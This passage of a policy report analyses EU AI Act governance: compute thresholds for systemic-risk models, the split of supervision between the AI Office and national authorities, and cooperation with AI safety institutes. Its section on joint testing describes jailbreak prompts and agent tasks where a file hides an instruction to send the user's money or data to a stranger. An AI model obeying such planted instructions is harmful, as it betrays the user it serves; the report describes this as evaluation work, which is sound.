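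The paper's compute figure is a further weakness. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3, trained on 771 billion tokens, and concludes that even this version is well above the guidelines' figure of 10^23 for general-purpose models. But the standard formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The larger number almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the open version, which the paper treats as the main danger because anyone can run it, is well below both of the Act's compute figures.

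The evidence of danger is also disputed. Qureshi and colleagues cite research by Peppin and others, who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. They reply that an attacker has to complete every step, so small gains multiply. As an invented example, if seven independent steps each succeed half the time, the chance of overall success is 0.8%. Raising four of them to 75% increases that chance to about 4%, five times as much. The argument is fair in general, but such gains help an attacker little if another step, such as obtaining materials, is nearly impossible. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's ratings are their own judgements, and they did not test them by experiment.

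Qureshi and colleagues make a stronger case that a gap exists than that Article 51 can fill it. Changing the compute threshold would not fill it either. A threshold low enough to cover the largest ESM3 model would also cover Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, and one low enough to cover the open version would also cover a great many harmless models. They also discuss an amendment that would let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which would be slow but legally sound. Rules specific to biological tools, perhaps in the proposed EU Biotech Act, seem more suitable still because biologists could write the tests. Qureshi and colleagues also mention export controls, but these would not address misuse inside the EU.

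### A higher figure or a different measure

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio has also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttals. (Article 52 already has one, but it is narrow.)

Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of its 33 models. If the threshold were raised tenfold to 10^26 FLOP, only two of those 25 would stay in the upper tier, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both of Mistral's models would leave it, which helps explain the French position. But if Epoch AI's forecast is right, about 30 models will exceed the higher threshold by the start of 2027, roughly as many as exceeded 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

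The proposal to cover the top 10 to 20 models avoids this problem and fits the Act's definition well. But a developer needs to know its duties before training, and its model's rank depends on competitors' secret plans. A compute threshold that the Commission revised every year and announced in advance would be more predictable. The Commission could set it to cover roughly the same number of models, though the actual number might differ.

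Capability tests could bring a model like DeepSeek-V3 under the stricter rules and exempt a large but weak one. Heim and Koessler reject them as a first filter because they come too late, but recommend combining them with compute. They also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. This would track capability more closely, but someone would have to measure how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers have little reason to reveal them.

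Another JRC study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), offers a framework for measuring and reporting how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The framework would supply information that the Act does not currently require providers to document.

Hacker and colleagues argue that a compute threshold can miss small models that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anyone uses. They also warn that several models trained on similar data can fail in the same way at the same time, even if none of them is especially powerful or popular. A tier that classifies models individually is poorly suited to that problem, whether it is based on compute, user numbers or another measure.

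Classifying models by a combination of compute, test results and reach still seems the most workable approach, as it did in 2023, provided that the Commission regularly raises the compute threshold. The Act already permits this approach, but it requires better data on use and a Commission willing to designate models.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission can change the threshold. After DeepSeek's success, a Commission spokesperson suggested that the current threshold covered "large numbers of models". Pinsent Masons noted that the Commission could raise it to reduce burdens or lower it to take account of models like DeepSeek's.

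In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief governments on an update at the AI Board's meeting of 18 September. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. The Joint Research Centre (2025) released its studies in October, in a collection of six that also covers capability tests and safety benchmarks. Outside experts wrote the studies, which do not represent the Commission's position.

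An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's text of the Act from late July, and it appears not to have changed since.

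The February note also moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list, though it was unclear whether that ruled out action in 2026. Raising the threshold before updating the criteria would be awkward, because more models would then depend on individual designation and the Commission would have to decide those cases using the existing criteria.

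## How the AI Office and national authorities came to share supervision

The Commission decides on the compute threshold and on individual designations because the 2024 Act made it the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, and so no supervisor for them. It left enforcement to national authorities and created a European AI Board, chaired by the Commission, to advise. In 2023 Parliament rewrote this part of the proposal to strengthen the EU's role, while the Council rewrote it to strengthen the role of the member states.

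### An agency, a board or the Commission

Parliament wanted a European AI Office with its own legal personality, separate from the Commission. The Office would have advised and coordinated the national authorities and monitored foundation models. The Council kept the European AI Board but gave governments more influence over it. Each member state would have sent one representative, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would have attended as an observer. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post from the time of the talks, points out that neither side wanted the EU to enforce the whole law.

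Existing EU law offered two precedents. In competition law, the Commission handles most cases above certain thresholds, although a 2003 reform gave national authorities a larger share of the work. National authorities enforce almost all data protection law. Each company that operates across borders has a lead authority, usually the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment. For many large American technology companies that country is Ireland, so the Irish regulator has had to lead many of the most important cases for the whole Union.

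Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argued that "no Member State alone would be able to properly handle big companies". Wolters Kluwer also favoured more centralised enforcement than in data protection, because it would give companies more legal certainty. It warned that scattered enforcement could scare away investors.

These arguments apply better to models than to products. A language model is the same in Helsinki as in Athens, and 27 authorities examining it would mostly repeat one another's work. The harm from a hiring tool depends more on local employers and labour law, which a national authority knows better than an official in Brussels.

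The Spanish presidency's proposal of 7 November 2023 followed this distinction. The Commission alone would enforce the duties on foundation models and investigate compliance, on its own initiative or after a complaint. According to Akin Gump, the Commission could have demanded access to a model, ordered the provider to comply and imposed sanctions. France, Germany and Italy blocked the talks two days later, but they objected to the duties, not to the choice of supervisor. The final Act kept central enforcement for models.

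### The AI Office and its advisers

The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before Parliament and the Council had formally approved the Act. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and has no legal personality, although Parliament had proposed a separate body with that name. The Act defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so a fine from the Office is a Commission decision, which a company can challenge in the EU courts.

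Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare three ways to organise supervision at EU level: inside a Commission department, which gives the Commission the most control; in an agency at arm's length; or through a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies. They prefer the third because it balances the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. The AI Office clearly follows the first design, as it sits inside a Commission department.

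A combined design could have let an agency test models and publish its findings while the Commission decided on designations and fines. The Commission could still have yielded to political pressure, but outsiders would have seen the evidence it was ignoring. The division would also have suited EU case law, which limits an agency's discretion. But a new agency would have needed its own founding law, budget and staff by August 2025, when the duties on models were due to apply.

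Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce model providers' duties in both tiers. A national authority cannot fine a model provider for poor documentation, but it can ask the Commission to act if it needs help with its own work. National authorities supervise most AI *systems*. Each member state needs at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out third-party checks on high-risk systems. It also needs a single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, describes this as the central contact for the AI Office and other member states' authorities.

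The AI Board resembles the one the Council wanted in 2023. It has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board advises and coordinates but cannot overrule the Commission or a national authority. Much of the practical cooperation happens in its sub-groups. In the European Commission's request for nominations, *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office describes one as a platform where market surveillance authorities can exchange information. Only those authorities and the Commission may attend. A second sub-group brings together the notifying authorities.

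The Board has more influence over codes of practice, because the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether a code is adequate. This assessment has become more important since July 2026, when the AI Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act.

At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Irish presidency chaired that meeting. A two-year term should allow more continuity than a six-month Council presidency.

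The Commission selects the independent experts who make up the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission may then investigate, after informing the Board. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

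The alert is most useful for a strong model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. Its developer has little reason to report it, and the AI Office may be busy with other models. An alert would make the model harder for the Commission to overlook, though it would not force a decision.

National authorities can consult the panel's experts too. The Omnibus simplified the fees, so countries that have to pay for advice pay the same rate as the Commission. This could help smaller countries that cannot employ such experts themselves.

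An advisory forum represents companies and civil society. Novelli and colleagues find some redundancy among the EU-level bodies and propose streamlining them. In November 2026, the leaders of the Board, the panel and the forum discussed how to work together, so their division of labour is still developing.

### One investigation at two levels

Suppose it is 2028 and the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. A Belgian recruitment company has built its CV tool on a closed model from an American developer. A rejected applicant complains to the Belgian market surveillance authority that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

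The authority has extensive powers over the recruitment company. It obtains the tool's documentation and logs, then submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool rates the man's CV higher in 620 pairs and the woman's higher in 380. The company removes the names and rewrites its instructions to the model, but further tests show that the tool still marks applicants down for details that are more common in women's CVs, such as a career break. The cause of the remaining bias may well be in the model.

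The authority therefore asks the developer how it selected its training data and whether it tested for bias. The developer must keep its technical documentation available to both the AI Office and national authorities, so it ought to hand over the information, but only the Commission can penalise a refusal. The developer cites trade secrets and sends a short summary that does not mention bias.

Article 75(3) lets a national authority send the AI Office a reasoned request for information about a model if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The Office then enforces access and must supply the relevant information within 30 days, and the authority must keep it confidential.

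The AI Office decides what is relevant, although the Belgian authority knows the case better. The deadline could be hard to meet if the developer resists, and the answer may be of little use because the developer may never have checked for bias. If the model is open and in the lower tier, there might be no technical documentation to request, so the authority would have to rely mainly on its own tests.

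Suppose instead the documents show that the developer knew about the bias and did not tell its customers. The Belgian authority can order the recruitment company to correct or withdraw its tool, but it cannot order the developer to change the model. It has to ask the Commission to consider whether the developer broke its duty to explain the model's limitations to downstream companies.

If the Commission does not act, one small company may lose its product while its competitors keep using the same model. Without the register that Bommasani proposed in 2023, the authority cannot easily find those competitors.

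### What the AI Omnibus changed

The procedure is different if the American developer itself sells the hiring tool. The 2024 Act gave the AI Office power to supervise a system when the same provider had developed both the system and the model. It did not expressly remove the national authorities' power to supervise such a system, so both could have supervised it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It said this would reduce "governance fragmentation" for developers, and also mentioned delays in designating national authorities.

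The Council accepted exclusive supervision but narrowed its scope. Its version left national authorities in charge of systems connected with regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border management, financial supervision and the courts. Parliament wanted fewer exceptions, mainly for regulated products and critical infrastructure.

The Council also gave the AI Office more discretion over whether to open proceedings. The Cypriot presidency's first compromise required the Office to open them whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The second only allowed it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

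By April the remaining dispute over the Office's powers was whether they should be exclusive. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the Office took no enforcement action. In the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, the presidency asked governments whether they could accept this and warned that, if they did, the relationship between national and EU action would need further work.

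Parliament and the Council probably changed their positions less than it seemed. In 2023, Parliament had wanted a strong EU body and the Council had wanted more influence for governments, and the two later appeared to have switched sides. But Parliament may have been trying in both negotiations to make sure that somebody enforced the rules, and the Council agreed to exclusive supervision only with exceptions for areas that governments guard closely, such as policing and the courts.

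The final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), kept exclusivity. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and the new division of powers has applied since 2 August.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models, in both tiers | AI Office |
| A system that uses another company's model | National authority |
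| A system that uses a model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A deployer that does not belong to the provider's group | National authority |
| Systems that EU institutions provide or use | EDPS |

Under the 2024 text, a company could have avoided the AI Office's supervision of its product by putting the model and the product in different subsidiaries. The Omnibus prevents this by covering providers that belong to the same "undertaking", roughly a corporate group.

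The exceptions for companies that use their own models cover:

- systems related to products under the EU's product-safety laws, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by police and border authorities, and certain systems provided by financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

Hiring is not on the list. The exception for the police covers only systems that the police themselves provide. If an American developer sells the police a tool based on the developer's own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police as deployer. This split will be awkward if nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the tool or from how officers used it.

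None of the exceptions apply to very large platforms and search engines. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so the AI Office now has two grounds for supervising it. The law also covers systems "integrated into" such a service. If the Belgian recruitment company offered its tool as an app inside ChatGPT, the AI Office could perhaps claim jurisdiction, even though the company does not own the model. The law does not make clear how closely an app must be connected to the service to count as integrated.

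Placing both laws under the Commission was meant to make enforcement more coherent. But under Recital 32, the authorities can use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having to supply evidence against themselves in another procedure, but it also gives a company with something to hide an easy way to stop the DSA team and the AI Office from using each other's information. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

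### When the AI Office declines to act

If the developer sells the hiring tool itself, the Belgian authority can no longer investigate it as the tool's provider. The authority can instead send the AI Office a request through Belgium's single point of contact, naming the company and explaining the suspected infringement. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. The authority may therefore wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will investigate, whereas the procedure for getting information about a model is supposed to take 30 days.

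The AI Office has to give reasons for a refusal, but the Belgian authority cannot then take over the case. It can still investigate Belgian employers that use the tool. It can make them supervise the rankings better or check the results, but it cannot make the developer fix the product. The applicant can also complain directly to the AI Office, which again does not have to investigate.

If the Office does act, it still needs the national authorities. They can carry out inspections in their own countries at its request. They must help when an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system. The Office must notify them before it removes a product from their market. The procedure for the Office's investigations of AI systems is partly unsettled. The Commission has drafted an implementing regulation on it, which the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing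 Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) addresses.

The law does less to ensure that the right national authority is informed. A provider under the AI Office's supervision reports serious incidents with high-risk systems to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the American developer has its representative in Dublin, the Office tells the Irish authority about an incident in Belgium, but the law does not expressly require anyone to tell the Belgian authority. The Office could easily solve this by also informing the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

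National equality bodies may have a similar problem. Under the amended Article 77, they request a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority responsible for it. For the developer's own hiring tool, that authority is presumably the AI Office, so a Belgian equality body investigating discrimination by a Belgian employer would have to apply to the AI Office rather than a Belgian authority. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

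### How ready the member states are

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Commission's official list included only eight of the 27 single points of contact, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing of 18 March 2026 quoted by the website Shadow AI Watch (2026). 高 (2026) still cited that count on 13 August in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A week earlier, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor.

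By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* states that the member states complied with their duty to notify their authorities. The two counts measure different things, since one country can have dozens of market surveillance authorities and still lack a single point of contact. Many countries already have separate bodies for medical devices, machinery, toys and banks. Even so, the Danish case makes it hard to accept that every country had complied. Having many authorities is also little evidence of readiness, because inspectors who know how to check products such as lifts may never have tested a language model.

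The missing contacts matter more since the Omnibus, because a national authority must now go through its country's contact to send requests about AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. A country without a contact may have trouble even asking the AI Office to act. The European Commission has said it may start infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline.

Legislators gave the delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This gives the authorities more time to prepare, but some rules already apply. Since August, for example, chatbot providers have had to make clear to users that they are not talking to a human. A user in Denmark could complain to the AI Office if ChatGPT broke this rule, but a complaint about a chatbot that a Danish shop had built on someone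 else's model would go to a national authority. According to B.T., that authority did not yet exist.

Novelli and colleagues compare ways a country could organise its supervision. A new agency could recruit specialists, but it would take a long time to set up and might know too little about individual industries. An existing authority would be ready sooner but might focus on its own sector. They consider a "competence center" inside an existing authority the most promising option, with lawyers and computer scientists forming teams for particular cases.

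Novelli and colleagues use Germany to show why no existing authority is an obvious choice. The information security office has technical expertise but does not cover all the regulatory questions. The data protection authorities know privacy law, while the Bundesnetzagentur regulates many sectors but may lack expertise in AI. The financial supervisor, BaFin, has experience with machine learning models in banking, so they suggest it as one possible host for the centre. According to CMS, the German government instead chose the Bundesnetzagentur as the main authority in its draft law, alongside many others.

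A competence centre seems especially suited to small countries, which could not staff a separate AI team in every sectoral authority. But it would compete with technology companies for engineers, and Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that recruitment could be difficult.

### Central or national supervision

Recruitment is also the best reason to supervise models centrally. Few people can test a leading model for dangerous capabilities, and spreading them across 27 countries would be wasteful. The AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people in autumn 2026. National authorities often have more relevant expertise on products. Novelli and colleagues point out that banking supervisors, for instance, have been examining machine learning models for years. The Omnibus sensibly leaves many financial systems to them.

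Neither level is fully independent of politics. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. Uuk summarises a *New York Times* report that Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The separate agency that Parliament wanted in 2023 would have been further from such decisions.

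National authorities also have conflicts of interest. France and Germany defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha during the negotiations, and it would have been unwise to give either government final authority over its national champion's models. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but governments choose and fund them. The European consumer organisation BEUC raised the issue with member states as early as June 2024, in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission is probably still the safer choice to supervise the largest developers, since it is less likely to depend on any one of them, but it may be more exposed to pressure from the US government.

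Central supervision should be faster in principle, because one authority can decide for the whole EU without first agreeing with 26 others. It can also become a bottleneck, because the AI Office has to choose among cases that 27 national authorities could work on at the same time. Lawsuits can cause further delay. Novelli and colleagues expect developers with "deep pockets" to contest their classification in court, as Zalando and Amazon did under the DSA, though a small national authority would have even more trouble with such a lawsuit.

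People who suffer harm will usually find it easier to deal with an authority in their own country, which works in their language and knows the local employers and courts. It can also notice a pattern in complaints that would look minor from Brussels. But protection then depends on where someone lives. Schrepel (2026) maps national AI laws and bills in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* and concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

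These considerations support supervising models centrally and products nationally. They also support an exception for products like ChatGPT, because the same company controls the model and the product, and millions of people in every member state use the product. The weakness of this exception is that the AI Office has exclusive power over such products but may decline to use it. Parliament's proposal to let national authorities step in would have been better. It could have led several countries to investigate the same company, but competition law already has a way to avoid such duplication. National authorities can apply the EU rules until the Commission opens its own case, and then they lose the power to act. A similar rule in the AI Act would have let the Belgian authority investigate the developer's hiring tool during the four months it now has to wait for an answer.

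## Working with AI safety institutes outside the EU

Other public bodies have more practice than the AI Office at examining advanced models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI Office with Britain's institute as of March 2025. By then, the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser.

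An AI safety institute is a government body that tests what advanced models can do and how people might misuse them, and develops better tests. Most institutes have no power over developers. A company lets them examine a model, often before release, because it wants expert advice or good relations with the government, and it can stop at any time. The AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that can demand access to a model and investigate infringements. If the British institute finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, it can warn the developer and British ministers, but it cannot delay the release. The AI Office could act on such a finding, but its safety unit is too small to produce many findings itself.

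### From Bletchley to a network without "safety" in its name

Britain set up its institute after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. In April 2024 the two countries agreed to develop tests together and exchange expertise. They modelled the partnership on the one between their intelligence agencies GCHQ and the NSA, according to The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests*.

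The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France also has its own seat. China founded an institute around the time of the February 2025 Paris summit but is not a member, so the AI Office has no counterpart through the network in the country where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train their models.

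In 2025 the British and American institutes, and then their international network, dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) early in the year, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December, with Britain as coordinator. The change made little difference to the AI Office, because the members had never taken joint decisions about dangerous models. A technical agenda may also have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. The American government, like the British, had declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI.

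The network's main product so far is a guide for third-party evaluators, completed in 2026 around a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. The guide could be quite useful in Brussels, because the Code of Practice relies on outside evaluators and the market for them is still immature. A common guide gives new firms a standard to work to and the AI Office a basis for criticising poor work.

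The AI Office's direct ties with other institutes vary. It has an administrative arrangement with Singapore's institute that covers exchanging information, joint testing and developing benchmarks. With the American institute, it had mostly held "technical dialogues" by March 2025. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested a memorandum with the British institute as a starting point. Britain signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026, under which the two countries' institutes share information on the capabilities of frontier models (UK government, *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*). The American institute is now a difficult partner. *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it had no head in early November 2026 and was moving closer to the White House.

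### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial on a single model before the San Francisco meeting. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this trial as a "proof-of-concept". The AI Office took part in both later exercises, and the United States is not listed as a participant in either.

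In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore's institute gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaks" (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at the participating institutes then judged the answers again in the languages they knew.

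Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. On privacy, however, English answers were worse than those in some other languages.

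The more useful finding for a regulator is that the language model judge and the human judges disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin and 8.3% of the French. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be sent for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the laboratory would need and recommended legal advice. The automated judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human judge rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

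Local law also affects the results. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts no longer tested for anything harmful under Canadian law. The AI Office would have the same problem with prompts on privacy or copyright, where EU law has its own rules. The office could save a lot of work by reusing another institute's transcripts, but it would have to grade them again.

It would also need to know which model produced them. Vij and colleagues do not report which of the two models scored 73.7%. They also give both models a size of 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the open version of Mistral Large has 123 billion, so either the name or the size seems to be wrong. This is a minor error in a study of methods, but a company facing a fine would use it to contest the results.

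The third joint testing exercise dealt with agents. Britain led the cybersecurity part, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (July 2025). Four months earlier, the Office had not done any technical evaluations.

Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Two models attempted 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the rest, the agent could do harm by being careless. For example, a user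 asked it to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. One model's best result in any language was about 57% and the other's about 35%, compared with top scores of about 99% in the earlier exercise, according to AISI. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The pass rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or if it sent the money, and in the carelessness tasks it could fail because it did not manage to use its tools. A 40% pass rate therefore does not mean that the agents acted dangerously in the other 60% of cases, and a regulator would want the harmful failures counted separately.

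In both exercises, the institutes cared more about methods than scores. The results are good evidence that the institutes can run a common test, but much weaker evidence that one authority can adopt another's conclusions. The exercises also avoided the harder problem of testing models that aren't publicly available, since anybody could download Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

### Who sees a new model first

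The clearest case of late access for the EU is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered it only to a limited number of approved partners because of the model's hacking abilities. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The French website BDM reports in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the negotiations took five months, which would mean that they began before the model came out.

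OpenAI had been quicker than Anthropic to give ENISA access. An EU spokesman said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic's delay was therefore not part of a general refusal to deal with the EU.

The US government may have contributed to the September agreement. In June it made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national-security grounds. Ursula von der Leyen replied that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI" (The Sun Daily, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the EU spokesman credited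 the agreement to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the US government.

The case is limited evidence of unequal treatment. The three months are measured against Anthropic's partners, so they do not show when the British or American institute received the model. ENISA also helps to defend networks and does not enforce the AI Act, which is the AI Office's job. The Office's powers might not have helped much, because the Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, and a developer could argue that a model it shares with a few chosen partners outside the EU is not on that market yet.

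Two weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A senior official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". The policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of usually testing leading models, including American ones, before release.

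The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report that Reuters summarises in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). So the foreign institute with the closest American ties lost and regained early access to new models in less than three weeks, though neither country changed its law. An institute that relies on agreements can get access faster than one that relies on a legal right, but its access is easier to lose.

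European politicians have looked for ways to get access to models earlier. *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 16 September von der Leyen called for international collaboration on testing frontier models and said she would invite the main developers for talks. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. That would remove the wait, but it would require either the companies' agreement or a new EU law.

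### What keeps institutes from sharing

An authority that has examined a model often cannot share its findings with other authorities. Article 78 of the Act protects the trade secrets and other confidential information that the Commission collects. It allows the Commission to exchange such information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if a confidentiality arrangement exists. But the British institute is not a regulator, so the article, read literally, would stop the AI Office from sending it a developer's safety report even under such an arrangement, unless the developer consented. The legislators could fix this by adding public testing bodies to the article.

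What the institutes can share with the AI Office depends on their agreements with developers. A company that lets AISI examine an unfinished model is voluntarily exposing the model's faults. If the findings went straight to the AI Office, which can fine the company, the company would have a good reason to show AISI less. Thurnherr and colleagues mention both parts of this problem: the British institute's access to company secrets and the AI Office's role as a regulator.

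One solution would be to let the AI Office open an inquiry based on an institute's findings, but require it to gather its own evidence before imposing a fine. This would not reassure every developer, since an inquiry is unwelcome in itself. But the alternative is worse, because an institute might know of a serious danger in a model on sale in the EU and be unable to warn anyone there.

National security concerns limit cooperation on the most valuable tests. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would still withhold test material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are two of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always examine. Thurnherr and colleagues likewise want institutes to work separately on sensitive evaluations, because each additional recipient increases the risk of leaks. The AI Office could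 benefit most from the British institute's work on weapons, but cooperation is easiest on less sensitive matters such as language coverage.

The authorities also choose their models differently. The AI Office has to supervise every model in the upper tier, including those that only just cross the compute threshold. AISI concentrates on the most advanced capabilities and has little reason to spend time on a model well behind the leaders, so there may be no foreign results to share for part of the upper tier.

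Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, complains that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers would remain free to choose, but their choices would be visible. Institutes could use the same taxonomy, because two of them can both report finding no danger when one tested for a week and the other for three months.

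### Three ways to cooperate

The proposals for closer cooperation fall into three groups:

| | Shared methods | Mutual recognition | Joint testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities share | Test designs, tools and guidance | Results and the evidence for them | Access to the model and confidential findings |
| What it requires in law | Nothing new | An international agreement and probably an amendment, if recognition is to be binding | The developer's consent and confidentiality rules that cover institutes |
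| Who supports it | The network, in its 2026 guide | Thurnherr and colleagues | Thurnherr and colleagues, for less sensitive tests |

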